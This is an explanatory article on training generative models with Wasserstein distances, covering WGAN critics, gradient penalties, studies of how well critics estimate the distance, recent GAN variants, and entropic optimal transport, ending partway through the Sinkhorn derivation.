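# Training generative models with Wasserstein distances, and why entropic regularisation shrinks what they learn

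## What does it mean to train a generator with a Wasserstein distance?

A generative model produces new examples that resemble existing ones, such as photographs, recordings or measurements of single cells. Training one requires a measure of how far the model's output is from the data, and a procedure for reducing it. A Wasserstein distance is one such measure, based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Computing it exactly is slow, so practitioners often add an entropy penalty to speed up the computation, but a model that minimises the penalised distance tends to be less spread out than the data.

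### From noise to samples

A generator is a function, usually a neural network, that turns random noise into samples. To make a picture, a program draws a list of random numbers z from a simple fixed distribution (a hundred independent Gaussian numbers, say) and feeds it to the network, which returns x = g_θ(z), where θ stands for all the network's adjustable weights. Since z is random, x is random too, so each choice of θ defines a distribution of pictures, P_θ. Training means choosing θ so that P_θ comes close to the target distribution, which the data came from. In practice, we have only a finite list of examples from the target.

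Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, likens the generator to a deterministic simulator, which easily produces data but usually gives no way to compute how probable a particular picture is. Any measure of how close the generated distribution is to the data therefore has to work from samples.

### Piles and holes

Suppose three piles of earth lie along a path, at 0, 1 and 5 metres from a gate, and hold 5, 3 and 2 barrow-loads. Three holes lie at 1, 3 and 6 metres, with room for 3, 4 and 3 loads. A transport plan, also called a coupling, lists how many loads go from each pile to each hole. It has to empty every pile and fill every hole. Here is one:

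| | Hole at 1 m (3 loads) | Hole at 3 m (4 loads) | Hole at 6 m (3 loads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile at 0 m (5 loads) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Pile at 1 m (3 loads) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pile at 5 m (2 loads) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each row sums to the size of its pile, and each column to the size of its hole. A pile may split between holes, as the first two do here. Without splitting, there would often be no plan, because a single pile could not fill two holes.

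Multiplying loads by metres gives 3×1 + 2×3 + 2×2 + 1×5 + 2×1 = 20 load-metres, or 2 metres per load. No plan has a lower average, because the piles lie on average 1.3 metres from the gate and the holes 3.3 metres, so the average load has to move at least 2 metres. This minimum is the Wasserstein distance W1, also known as the earth mover's distance.

Another plan also totals 20 load-metres. The three loads at the 1-metre mark go straight into the hole beside them, and the loads from the gate go past them, four to the hole at 3 metres and one to the hole at 6. The tie breaks if long trips count for more than in proportion to their length. With squared distances, the first plan totals 56 and the second 74. No plan has a lower squared total than the first, because no load overtakes another in the best plan on a line. Dividing 56 by ten loads and taking the square root gives W2, about 2.37 metres.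 A plan that spreads every pile over all three holes in proportion to their size totals 28 load-metres without squaring, against the minimum of 20. The entropy penalty pushes plans towards this kind of spreading.

For general distributions P and Q, a transport plan π is a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) whose first coordinate follows P and whose second follows Q. Writing Π(P, Q) for the set of all such plans,

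$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\int \|x-y\|\,d\pi(x,y),\qquad W_2(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\int \|x-y\|^2\,d\pi(x,y)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

In training, the generated samples are the piles and the data points are the holes. Many formulas use the cost ½‖x−y‖² instead of ‖x−y‖², which leaves the best plan unchanged and makes the least cost ½W2².

Both quantities are true distances, so they reach zero only when the two distributions coincide. Peyré (2025) proves in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that the squared W2 equals the squared distance between the two means plus the squared W2 between the distributions after shifting both to mean zero. If a generator's output has the right mean but too little spread, the error appears entirely in the second term.

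### Two parallel lines

The standard example of why one might prefer the Wasserstein distance to other ways of comparing distributions comes from *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017). The target is the uniform distribution on a vertical segment of length 1 in the plane, at horizontal position 0. The generator has a single parameter θ and maps a uniform random number z to the point (θ, z), so its samples fill a parallel segment at horizontal position θ. The correct value is θ = 0.

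Every generated point has to move at least |θ| to cross the gap, and sliding each one straight across achieves this minimum, so W1 = |θ|. The slope is +1 when θ is positive and −1 when θ is negative, so gradient descent, which moves θ a little way downhill at each step, moves it toward 0 from any starting point.

Now take the Jensen–Shannon divergence, an older measure of difference. Let M be the equal mixture of P and Q. Then

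$$JS(P,Q)=\tfrac12 KL(P\|M)+\tfrac12 KL(Q\|M),$$

where KL(P‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under P of the logarithm of the density ratio between P and M. As long as the two segments do not touch, P has exactly twice the density of M at every point of its own segment. The same goes for Q. Both terms in the sum therefore contain log 2, and JS equals log 2, about 0.69, whether the segments stand five units apart or a thousandth of a unit. At θ = 0 it drops to zero. As a function of θ this is a plateau with a single missing point, and its slope is zero everywhere that a slope exists. KL between the segments themselves behaves worse still: it is infinite until they coincide.

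The comparison is fair to how generative adversarial networks (GANs) were trained at the time. In the original GAN, a discriminator network learns to tell generated samples from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. Chen shows that, with the best possible discriminator, the generator minimises −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. GANs did train in practice, because real discriminators are not optimal and practitioners usually alter the generator's loss to strengthen its gradients. But improving the discriminator brought training closer to the plateau.

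The lines don't have to be parallel for this problem to occur. It also occurs when the two distributions overlap only in a set of measure zero, like two curves that cross at a point. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that low-dimensional surfaces in general position meet this way.

Their general theorem covers ordinary feedforward networks. If the noise has a finite average size, W1 between P_θ and the target is continuous in θ and differentiable almost everywhere, which is not guaranteed for JS or KL. The theorem applies to the exact distance and doesn't show how to compute it; a Wasserstein GAN estimates it with a second network, the critic. It also doesn't show whether gradient descent on a network's weights, a non-convex problem, reaches a good solution.

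### Why likelihood fails on thin surfaces

The classical way to fit a distribution is maximum likelihood, which chooses the θ that gives the observed data the highest probability density. This method fails for generators of this kind. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers. If the noise has a hundred numbers, the generator's outputs fill at most a hundred-dimensional surface in that space. Such a surface has no volume, so the generated distribution has no density in the ordinary sense. A real photograph will almost surely lie slightly off the surface, where the model assigns zero probability, so its log-likelihood is minus infinity.

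The usual fix is to add random noise to each output, which thickens the surface until it covers the data. This takes a lot of noise. Arjovsky and colleagues cite a case where the noise that maximised the likelihood had a standard deviation of about 0.1 per pixel, on pixels scaled between 0 and 1, and they note that papers then left this noise out of the samples they displayed. A noise term that is added to compute the likelihood but removed from the displayed samples is a poor description of the data. W1 and W2 don't require the model to have a density, so they don't need the added noise.

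### The statistical form of the idea

Statisticians had the principle before anyone applied it to neural networks. Bassetti, Bodini and Regazzini (2006), in *On minimum Kantorovich distance estimators*, studied estimators that minimise a Kantorovich distance (another name for a Wasserstein distance) between a statistical model and the empirical distribution, which puts equal weight on each of the n observed data points. In symbols, with p equal to 1 or 2,

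$$\hat\theta_n=\arg\min_{\theta}\;W_p(\hat P_n,\,P_\theta).$$

They examined when such a minimiser exists and when it is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true parameter as the data accumulate. Their results assume that some θ reproduces the data's distribution exactly. *On parameter estimation with the Wasserstein distance* (Bernton, Jacob and colleagues, 2017) dropped that assumption, which no image generator is likely to meet. Under mild conditions, the estimate converges to the θ whose distribution is closest to the true one in W_p, which may differ from the θ that maximum likelihood would find. The same paper shows why KL and total variation (the largest gap between the probabilities two distributions give to any one event) cannot replace W_p in the formula. KL is infinite for any model that puts probability outside the observed points, and total variation is 1 for any model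 with a smooth density, however good.

Bernton and colleagues add a variant closer to actual training. It uses m simulated samples instead of the full P_θ and minimises the expected distance between those samples and the data. One may hope that the two versions agree when m is large, but they can differ when m is small, as in a training batch, and this difference causes some of the problems discussed later. Genevay, Peyré and Cuturi (2017) applied minimum Kantorovich estimation to neural generators in *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences*. By their account, the idea had stayed entirely theoretical for the previous decade.

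W_p is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the exact distance does not by itself favour distributions narrower than the target. If the generator is flexible enough to match the target, doing so is the unique best outcome. A less flexible generator can be pulled toward averages even without entropic regularisation. For example, a generator that can output only one point minimises W2 by placing that point at the mean of the data, which for data spread evenly around a ring is the empty centre.

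### Eight clusters on a circle

The errors a trained generator makes need separate names because they have separate causes. For example, a target distribution might consist of eight discs of radius 0.1, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 2. Each disc holds an eighth of the probability, spread uniformly. The eight discs together are the distribution's support, the set of places where it puts probability. Each disc is a mode, a separate cluster or peak.

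Mode shrinkage means that the learned modes, or the whole distribution, are narrower than in the data and drawn toward a mean. On this target, each disc can contract toward its own centre, or the whole ring can contract toward the middle of the circle. Mode dropping means that the generator never produces some of the modes. Blurring is the opposite of shrinkage, where the learned distribution is wider than the data and samples fall in gaps that contain no data. The definition of W2 gives the size of each error.

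| Generated distribution | Error | W2 to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Discs in the right places, radius 0.05 | Mode shrinkage | 0.04 |
| Discs of the right size, on a circle of radius 1.7 | Mode shrinkage | 0.30 |
| Every second disc missing, the other four doubled in weight | Mode dropping | about 1 |
| Discs in the right places, radius 0.5 | Blurring | 0.28 |

The exact distance penalises all four, but very unevenly. In the first row the generator covers only a quarter of the target's area, yet W2 is barely affected because no probability has to move far. Simpler checks miss some failures. Counting clusters detects neither kind of shrinkage. Comparing means and covariances detects both but misses the dropped discs, because four evenly spaced discs with doubled weights have exactly the same mean and covariance as the original eight.

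The noise added in likelihood training causes blurring. Mode dropping is the classic failure of GANs. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute it to the optimal generator for a fixed discriminator, which puts all its output on the few points the discriminator scores highest. Chen notes that adversarial training, unlike likelihood training, does not penalise a model for missing observed data. Shrinkage comes from averaging. If the plan matches one generated point to several data points and the cost is squared distance, the position that minimises the cost is the average of those data points, which lies inside the region they span.

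## How does a Wasserstein GAN use the distance, and how well does it measure it?

Computing W1 from its definition means searching all transport plans for the one with the smallest average distance moved, which is infeasible for distributions of pictures. Arjovsky and colleagues avoided this by using a theorem that replaces the search for a plan with a search for a scoring function, which a neural network can carry out at least approximately. Their method, the Wasserstein GAN, trains two networks against each other, a generator and a critic that scores each picture.

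### Scores instead of plans

Suppose a function f gives every point a score, and the scores of two points never differ by more than the distance between them. Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz, which means that its slope never exceeds 1. Write Q for the target distribution and take any transport plan π between the generator's distribution P_θ and Q. The first coordinate of π follows P_θ and the second follows Q, so

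$$\mathbb E_{y\sim Q}[f(y)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim P_\theta}[f(x)]=\int \big(f(y)-f(x)\big)\,d\pi(x,y)\;\le\;\int\|x-y\|\,d\pi(x,y).$$

The left-hand side does not depend on the plan, and the right-hand side does not depend on f. Every permitted f therefore gives a lower bound on the cost of every plan, including the cheapest. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem adds that the best f reaches the bound:

$$W_1(P_\theta,Q)=\max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\ \mathbb E_{y\sim Q}[f(y)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim P_\theta}[f(x)].$$

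In the previous section's example with the piles of earth, let each point's score be its distance from the gate. The holes then have an average score of 3.3 and the piles 1.3. The difference of 2 equals the average distance a load travels under the best plan.

The best f also shows which way each generated sample should move. If the optimal plan sends x to y, f has to rise by the full distance between them. Its slope cannot exceed 1, so it must rise at a slope of exactly 1 along the whole straight line from x to y. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) proved in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that wherever f has a gradient on that line, the gradient has length 1 and points straight at y. The push on a sample is therefore equally strong however far it has to move, whereas with squared distance it would weaken as the sample approached its destination.

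For the generator's weights, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that

$$\nabla_\theta W_1(P_\theta,Q)=-\,\mathbb E_z\big[\nabla_\theta f(g_\theta(z))\big]$$

whenever both sides are well defined. One might expect a further term, because the best f changes when θ does. But f already sits at a maximum, where a small change in f has no first-order effect on the value. So reducing W1 amounts to adjusting the generator until its pictures score higher.

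### Five critic steps, then one generator step

A computer can't search all functions of slope at most 1, so the Wasserstein GAN searches the functions that one network can represent. Each round of training in the original algorithm goes as follows.

1. The program draws 64 real pictures and 64 generated ones, and computes the average score of the real ones minus that of the generated ones.
2. It adjusts the critic's weights to increase this difference. It uses the optimiser RMSProp, which scales each step by the recent size of the gradient, with a learning rate of 0.00005.
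3. It clips the critic's weights: any weight outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 goes back to the nearer end of the range.
4. After five such critic updates, it draws 64 fresh noise vectors and adjusts the generator once, to raise the average score of its pictures.

Clipping the critic's weights limits its slope to some unknown number K, which depends on the network's design. Replacing the slope limit of 1 with K in the dual formula multiplies the maximum, W1, by K. The critic's score difference therefore estimates K times W1, provided that the clipped network can represent a function close to the best one.

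Arjovsky and colleagues argued that one can, and should, train this critic as close to its optimum as possible. The Wasserstein distance doesn't plateau as the Jensen–Shannon divergence does, so a better critic only makes the gradient more reliable. They also argued that this training should prevent mode collapse, in which a generator produces very little variety, because an optimal critic never stays fixed long enough for the generator to crowd onto its highest-scoring points.

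The experiments used photographs of bedrooms at 64 by 64 pixels. The critic's estimate fell as the samples improved, both for a standard convolutional generator and for a plain fully connected one. In a third run, with learning rates so high that training failed, the estimate stayed flat and the samples did not improve. For an ordinary GAN, the comparable estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence often stayed near its maximum of 0.69 or rose while the pictures got better. Practitioners valued the critic's estimate because it let them tell whether training was working without inspecting samples by eye. But the estimate is scaled by K, which depends on the critic, so it could not be used to compare models with different critics.

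In the same paper, Arjovsky and colleagues tested robustness with three generators: the standard one, a version with fewer filters and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales signals using statistics of the whole batch), and the fully connected network. The Wasserstein GAN produced recognisable samples with all three. The ordinary GAN failed on the second and showed marked mode collapse on the third. Arjovsky and colleagues reported no sign of mode collapse in any Wasserstein run, but they judged this by looking at sheets of samples, which would reveal a generator that repeats itself but not one that omits a rare kind of bedroom or varies too little within each kind. Wasserstein GAN training became unstable when the critic used a momentum-based optimiser or when learning rates were high.

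### From clipped weights to a gradient penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called clipping a terrible way to limit the slope. Gulrajani and colleagues tested it by training clipped critics to their optimum on small artificial datasets, using real data plus Gaussian noise in place of a trained generator's output. The critics learned very simple functions that ignored the finer structure of the data. To reach the greatest slope that clipping allows, training pushes most weights to one end of the permitted range or the other, so the network has little freedom to represent complicated functions.

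Clipping caused more problems in deeper critics. With a 12-layer critic and clipping limits of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer, so the critic needed careful tuning to train at all.

Their replacement acts on the slope directly. A differentiable function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its gradient has length at most 1 everywhere, so they added a penalty to the critic's loss:

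$$L=\mathbb E_{x\sim P_\theta}[D(x)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim Q}[D(y)]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\hat x}\Big[\big(\|\nabla_{\hat x}D(\hat x)\|-1\big)^2\Big],\qquad \lambda=10.$$

Here D is the critic, and each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real picture and a generated one. The method uses these points because, by the theorem about slopes, the ideal critic has gradient length 1 on lines between matched points. The optimal matching is unknown, though, so the program pairs real and generated pictures at random. The penalty also raises slopes that are below 1, which the Lipschitz condition does not require. Gulrajani and colleagues found that this two-sided penalty did slightly better than a one-sided penalty, which acts only on slopes above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

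The main result was that the penalised Wasserstein loss trained more reliably than the ordinary GAN loss. They drew 200 network designs at random, varying depth, width, activation function and normalisation, and trained each on small ImageNet photographs with both losses. They rated the results by Inception score, which uses a trained image classifier to reward recognisable and varied pictures (higher is better). With a score of 5 as the threshold for success, 147 designs succeeded only with the Wasserstein loss, 42 with both losses, 11 with neither, and none only with the ordinary loss. With a threshold of 7, 104 succeeded only with the Wasserstein loss, 5 with both, 90 with neither, and 1 only with the ordinary loss.

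The penalty helped less on network designs that both losses could train. Gulrajani and colleagues described sample quality on equivalent designs as comparable. Their method took longer than a standard GAN on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of object. The method's record Inception score of 7.86 for training without labels came from a deeper network, which the method made it possible to use.

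*Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) points out that the gradient penalty acts only at the sampled points, so a finite training run leaves large parts of the space unchecked. Gulrajani and colleagues also found that a critic can overfit. When they trained on only 1,000 handwritten digits, the critic's estimate on the training images diverged from its estimate on held-out ones, and at that point it no longer measured the distance between the distributions.

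### Does the critic measure W1?

Three studies checked the critic against exact distances. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, compared weight clipping and the gradient penalty with a method that enforces the constraint exactly on each batch. For a critic f, this third method, the c-transform, gives each point y in the other batch the score

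$$f^c(y)=\min_{j}\{\|x_j-y\|-f(x_j)\},$$

where the x_j are the points of the first batch. This is the largest score that keeps the pair of functions within the rules of the dual problem, so the critic itself needs no slope limit.

In their first test, Mallasto and colleagues split a dataset in two and trained each critic on 500 pairs of batches of 64 images. They then froze the critic and compared its estimates on fresh batches with exact values from a standard solver. On CIFAR-10 the average error was 27.3 for clipping and 27.1 for the gradient penalty, compared with 1.5 for the c-transform. The exact distances between batches of this size are only about 27, so the first two estimates must have been close to zero.

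This test is harsher on the first two methods than it seems. Both halves come from the same dataset, so their underlying distributions are essentially identical. Two small batches of photographs are still far apart because no two photographs are alike, but a critic that had learned the distance between the distributions would also have given an estimate near zero.

A second test avoids this ambiguity by taking two fixed sets of 512 images and asking only for the distance between those sets.

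| Dataset | Exact W1 | c-transform | Gradient penalty | Weight clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.65 | 12.64 | 4.21 | 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.78 | 24.77 | 11.10 | 4.00 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 43.07 | 43.06 | 28.17 | 20.93 |

These critics trained for 500 steps on the full sets. Longer training helped the slower methods, but in a run on CIFAR-10 neither had fully converged after 15,000 steps.

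Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, trained the penalised critic for 300,000 steps, whereas a critic in real training typically gets at most ten before the generator changes. They used batches of 64 from two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, whose exact distance was 41.21. A critic steeper than 1 inflates its estimate, so they divided each estimate by the steepest slope they could find. The corrected estimates were about a tenth of the exact distance across a range of penalty strengths, batch sizes, learning rates and network designs.

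The critic's estimate was also poor in two dimensions, so the high dimension of images was not the only cause. Stanczuk and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN on a two-dimensional mixture of eight Gaussians, where 1,000 samples give an accurate W1. At the end of training, the true distance was 6.92 times the critic's normalised estimate. The normalisation divides by the critic's steepest slope, which would give the right answer if the critic were equally steep everywhere, so the shortfall suggests that it was much steeper in some places than in others. Stanczuk and colleagues also found that the loss on faces stayed level while the pictures improved, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues had reported falling loss curves for bedrooms.

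Neither study could check the gradient, which is poorly defined between finite sets of points. In *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (2022), Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev solved this by constructing pairs of distributions for which both W1 and its gradient are known exactly. They chose a function u of slope 1, made by taking the lowest of several cones at each point, and moved every point of a starting distribution some way down its cone, toward the tip. Since u changes at slope 1 along each move, the lower-bound argument from the dual formula proves that these moves form an optimal transport plan and that u is a best scoring function.

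In the image tests, the starting distribution was the output of a GAN trained on CelebA or CIFAR-10, with slight noise added. The moved pictures served as the "bad" samples that a generator would have to improve. The table compares a gradient-penalty critic with exact transport between two random samples of 4,096 pictures. Direction is the cosine between the estimated and true gradients, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

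| Image pair | True W1 | Critic: W1 | Critic: direction | Exact on samples: W1 | Exact on samples: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 1 cone | 58.2 | 212.1 | 0.96 | 66.0 | 0.64 |
| Faces, 16 cones | 29.8 | 64.4 | 0.92 | 53.5 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 cone | 29.7 | 66.3 | 0.94 | 31.2 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 cones | 18.8 | 36.2 | 0.92 | 25.3 | 0.55 |

The critic overestimates the distance by a factor of about two to four because the penalty allows its slope to exceed 1, and by more when the distance is larger. If one generated point lies at distance d from one data point, and the critic has constant slope s between them, its objective is s·d − λ(s − 1)², which is greatest at s = 1 + d/(2λ). With λ = 10, the score difference between the points is d + d²/20. For the four true distances in the table, this formula gives 228, 74, 74 and 37, close to the critic's actual estimates even though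 the benchmark distributions are far from single points. The relative error shrinks as the generator approaches the data.

Clipping did much worse. Its estimates exceeded 100 on all four pairs, and its directions scored between 0.25 and 0.48.

### Useful gradients from an inaccurate distance

Korotin and colleagues stress that the generator is updated using only the gradient of the loss, not its value. The table shows that a method can estimate one well and the other badly. On the first pair of faces, exact transport between samples comes within 14 per cent of the true W1 but gets the gradient's direction substantially wrong. The critic overstates the distance almost fourfold but gets the direction nearly right. Its gradient is also too long, but this matters less because RMSProp and Adam divide each step by the gradient's recent size.

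This reply has limits. On artificial distributions in 128 dimensions, the critic's direction scored 0.92 when the true function had 4 cones but only 0.56 when it had 256. Each image critic also had 20,000 steps on a fixed pair of distributions, which a critic never gets during GAN training. Korotin and colleagues did not train any generators.

Estimating the distance more accurately has not always produced better generators. Mallasto and colleagues trained a generator with each method on celebrity faces for 50,000 steps. The c-transform tracked the distance between batches far better than the other methods, but its faces were blurry and looked like averages of groups of faces. The gradient penalty produced the best pictures, even though its estimates were inaccurate. Clipping was also inaccurate and produced nothing meaningful, so inaccuracy does not by itself lead to good pictures. Stanczuk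 and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger network and found the same blur.

"Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)" gives two reasons for the conclusion in its title. One is that W1 is based on the distance between pixels, which matches human judgement poorly. Two photographs of the same person in different light can be further apart than photographs of two different people. The other is that limiting the critic's slope stabilises GAN training whatever the loss. In the paper's experiments on a small artificial dataset, a slope-limited critic improved an ordinary GAN as well as a Wasserstein GAN, although the Jensen–Shannon divergence requires no such limit. The paper also cites a large comparison from 2017 in which no GAN loss consistently beat the others once each had well-chosen settings.

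The second reason fits the evidence well. The first is weaker than it seems, because exact W1 is zero only at the target, however poorly pixel distance matches perception. Pixel distance can only affect which errors an imperfect generator makes, or which output is best when small batches stand in for the distributions. The c-transform accurately estimates only the distance between batches, which can have its minimum away from the target. Stanczuk and colleagues tried to reduce the batch error with a large entropy penalty, and the faces stayed blurry, but a large penalty also distorts the loss.

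### Missing modes without entropy

Neither the dual formula nor the algorithm of Arjovsky and colleagues contains an entropy term. If a Wasserstein GAN of this kind loses part of its data, entropic shrinkage cannot be the cause. (Variants that replace the critic with Sinkhorn's algorithm do include entropy.)

A Wasserstein GAN does miss some of the variety in its training data. A common test is StackedMNIST, whose images combine three handwritten digits into one colour picture, giving 1,000 equally common combinations, or modes. A separate classifier then identifies the combination in each generated picture. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gradient-penalty Wasserstein GAN covered 959 of the 1,000 modes, compared with 99 for an early convolutional GAN.

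The argument that mode collapse is impossible depends on an optimal critic, and the accuracy studies show that trained critics are far from optimal. Between critic updates, the generator can still lower its loss by concentrating its samples where the current critic's scores are highest. Small batches may also cause mode collapse, since they bias the gradient.

The gradient penalty also pushes the generator away from the correct answer, even when it already matches the data exactly. At that point every critic gives real and generated pictures the same average score, so only the penalty affects the critic. The ideal critic would be flat, but the penalty is smallest when the slope is 1, so the critic slopes in some direction and the generator follows it. Huang and colleagues give this as the reason training with this penalty fails to converge.

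### Adversarial training since 2025

By 2025 diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many small steps, had displaced GANs in most image generation. Huang and colleagues argued that the difficulty of training GANs came from poor losses and outdated networks. Their loss compares real and generated pictures in pairs, a form known as relativistic. With scores oriented so that real pictures score high, the discriminator minimises, and the generator maximises,

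$$\mathbb E_{z,\,x}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\,D(g_\theta(z))-D(x)}\big)\Big],$$

where x is now a real picture. The Wasserstein critic uses the same difference of scores but without the logarithm and exponential.

Pairing is meant to prevent mode dropping. An ordinary discriminator can separate real from generated pictures with one boundary, and the generator can lower its loss by moving every sample to the same place just across it. Scoring each generated picture against a real one in effect puts a boundary near every real picture. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the paired loss has no local minima at which modes are missing, but they prove that gradient descent on it fails to converge for some data distributions.

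To fix this, they add two penalties on the squared length of the discriminator's gradient, one for real pictures and one for generated ones. The target slope is 0 instead of 1, so a generator that has reached the data is not pushed away from it. They prove that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to the solution, but in practice it needed both.

| Loss on StackedMNIST (same small network) | Modes covered, of 1,000 | KL divergence from equal frequencies |
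|---|---|---|
| Paired loss, both penalties | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary GAN loss, both penalties | 693 | 0.93 |
| Either loss, penalty on real pictures only | training diverged | training diverged |

The final model, R3GAN, uses a more modern network and also covers all 1,000 modes, with a KL divergence of 0.029, compared with 0.73 for the gradient-penalty Wasserstein GAN. These figures measure only mode dropping and cannot rule out mode shrinkage, because the classifier would give the same counts even if each digit combination had lost most of its variation in handwriting.

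R3GAN also did well on image quality. On ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels, it reached a FID of 2.09 in a single network pass, against 2.23 for a strong diffusion model that needs 79 passes. On faces at 256 by 256, it scored 2.75 against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, the standard GAN for faces. The new loss accounts for only part of these gains. In a shorter run on the same faces, switching to it lowered the FID from 12.46 to 11.65, and modernising the network lowered it further to 7.05. But Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the new network trainable.

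They also measured recall, roughly the share of real pictures that fall within the region the generated ones cover. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, R3GAN scored 0.59, slightly below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models but well above the 0.48 of BigGAN-deep, an earlier GAN. They did not test the method on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating images from text.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) did test on larger pictures, in *Adversarial Flow Models*. An ordinary GAN lets the generator send any piece of noise to any picture, as long as the overall distribution comes out right. Lin and colleagues attribute much of the instability of GANs to this freedom, and instead encourage one fixed mapping from noise to data. According to *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026), the discriminator compares scores through the same logistic function of a difference, and an extra term, which is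 a transport cost, keeps each output close to the generator's input. If the distance is squared, the best generator turns noise into data with the least total movement, as in the definition of W2. This movement runs from the noise to the generated pictures, whereas a Wasserstein GAN measures it from the generated pictures to the data.

On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, the largest standard-depth model, with 28 layers, reached an FID of 2.38 in one pass. Versions with 56 and 112 layers reached 2.08 and 1.94, also in one pass, and beat 28-layer models that used the same computation over two or four passes. These models jump between chosen moments on the path from noise to data. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* identifies this as their main limitation, because it is unclear how to extend adversarial training to a continuous path.

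## Why is entropy added to the transport problem, and how is it then solved?

A Wasserstein GAN trains a critic instead of searching for a transport plan, but one can also keep the plan and make the search easier. At each training step, the program draws a batch of generated points and a batch of data points, finds a plan between them, and moves the generated points accordingly. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018) reports that finding the best plan exactly takes on the order of n³ log n operations for n points on each side, so doubling the batch multiplies the work by a little more than eight. *Understanding Entropic Regularization in GANs* (Reshetova, Bai and colleagues, 2021) notes that the computation can quickly become prohibitive beyond several hundred points.

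### The penalised cost

In 2013 Marco Cuturi proposed a small change that makes the problem much easier to solve. The entropic transport cost between P and Q is

$$OT_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\int \tfrac12\|x-y\|^2\,d\pi(x,y)+\varepsilon\,KL(\pi\,\|\,P\otimes Q).$$

Here P⊗Q is the independent plan, which spreads the mass of every generated point over all of Q in the same proportions. The KL term measures how far π is from that plan, or equivalently how much information a generated point's position gives about the data points it goes to. For fixed P and Q, a smaller KL term means a more spread-out plan with higher entropy, which is why the term is called an entropy penalty. The strength of this penalty is set by ε > 0.

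Suppose P and Q are the same distribution, with half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and let ε = 0.5. The exact plan leaves everything in place and has no transport cost. But its KL term is log 2, about 0.69, so it pays a penalty of 0.35. The independent plan pays no penalty, but it moves half of the mass a distance of 1, which costs 0.25. A plan between these two does better than either. If a share s of the mass at each point crosses to the other point, the total is

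$$\frac{s}{2}+\varepsilon\big[\log 2+s\log s+(1-s)\log(1-s)\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives s = 1/(1 + e^{1/(2ε)}). At ε = 0.5 this is 0.27, so about 27% of the mass at each point goes to the other point, although the two distributions are identical. The transport cost is 0.13 and the penalty 0.06, so OT_ε between the distribution and itself is about 0.19. The Sinkhorn divergence, a later correction, subtracts such self-costs.

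The same formula shows what happens as ε changes.

| ε | Share of mass that crosses | Transport cost | Penalty | OT_ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.003 | 0.065 | 0.069 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.134 | 0.055 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.030 | 0.219 |
| 5 | 48% | 0.238 | 0.006 | 0.244 |

The results at both ends of this table hold generally. As ε tends to infinity, the plan tends to the independent one. The independent plan is always allowed and has zero KL penalty, so the best plan's total can't exceed the independent plan's transport cost. Since transport costs are not negative, ε times the KL term is also at most that fixed number, so the KL term shrinks at least as fast as 1/ε. With a very large ε, the plan therefore ignores which points are near each other, and a generator trained on it gets no information about individual modes.

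As ε tends to 0, the plan tends to an exact optimal plan. For distributions on a bounded region of d-dimensional space, Genevay and colleagues (2018) prove that OT_ε exceeds the exact cost by at most roughly 2dε log(1/ε) when ε is small. Several exact plans can tie, as they did for the piles of earth when the cost was plain distance. Peyré proves that, for finite sets of points, the limit is then the tied plan with the highest entropy.

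### Why the optimal plan has a simple form

Let the generated points be x_1, …, x_n with weights a_i, and the data points y_1, …, y_m with weights b_j. In a training batch, every weight is usually 1/n or 1/m. A plan is a table of numbers π_ij with row sums a_i and column sums b_j. The cost of each entry is C_ij = ½‖x_i − y_j‖².

The best table has no zeros. The slope of t log t is minus infinity at t = 0, so moving a tiny amount of mass into an empty entry lowers the penalty by more than it can raise the transport cost. This holds for every ε, however small. Since all the entries are positive, ordinary calculus applies. Introduce a multiplier f_i for each row sum and g_j for each column sum, and set the derivative with respect to π_ij to zero:

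$$C_{ij}+\varepsilon\log\frac{\pi_{ij}}{a_ib_j}+\varepsilon-f_i-g_j=0.$$

After absorbing the lone ε into f_i, this gives

$$\pi_{ij}=\underbrace{a_ie^{f_i/\varepsilon}}_{u_i}\;\underbrace{e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}}_{K_{ij}}\;\underbrace{b_je^{g_j/\varepsilon}}_{v_j}.$$

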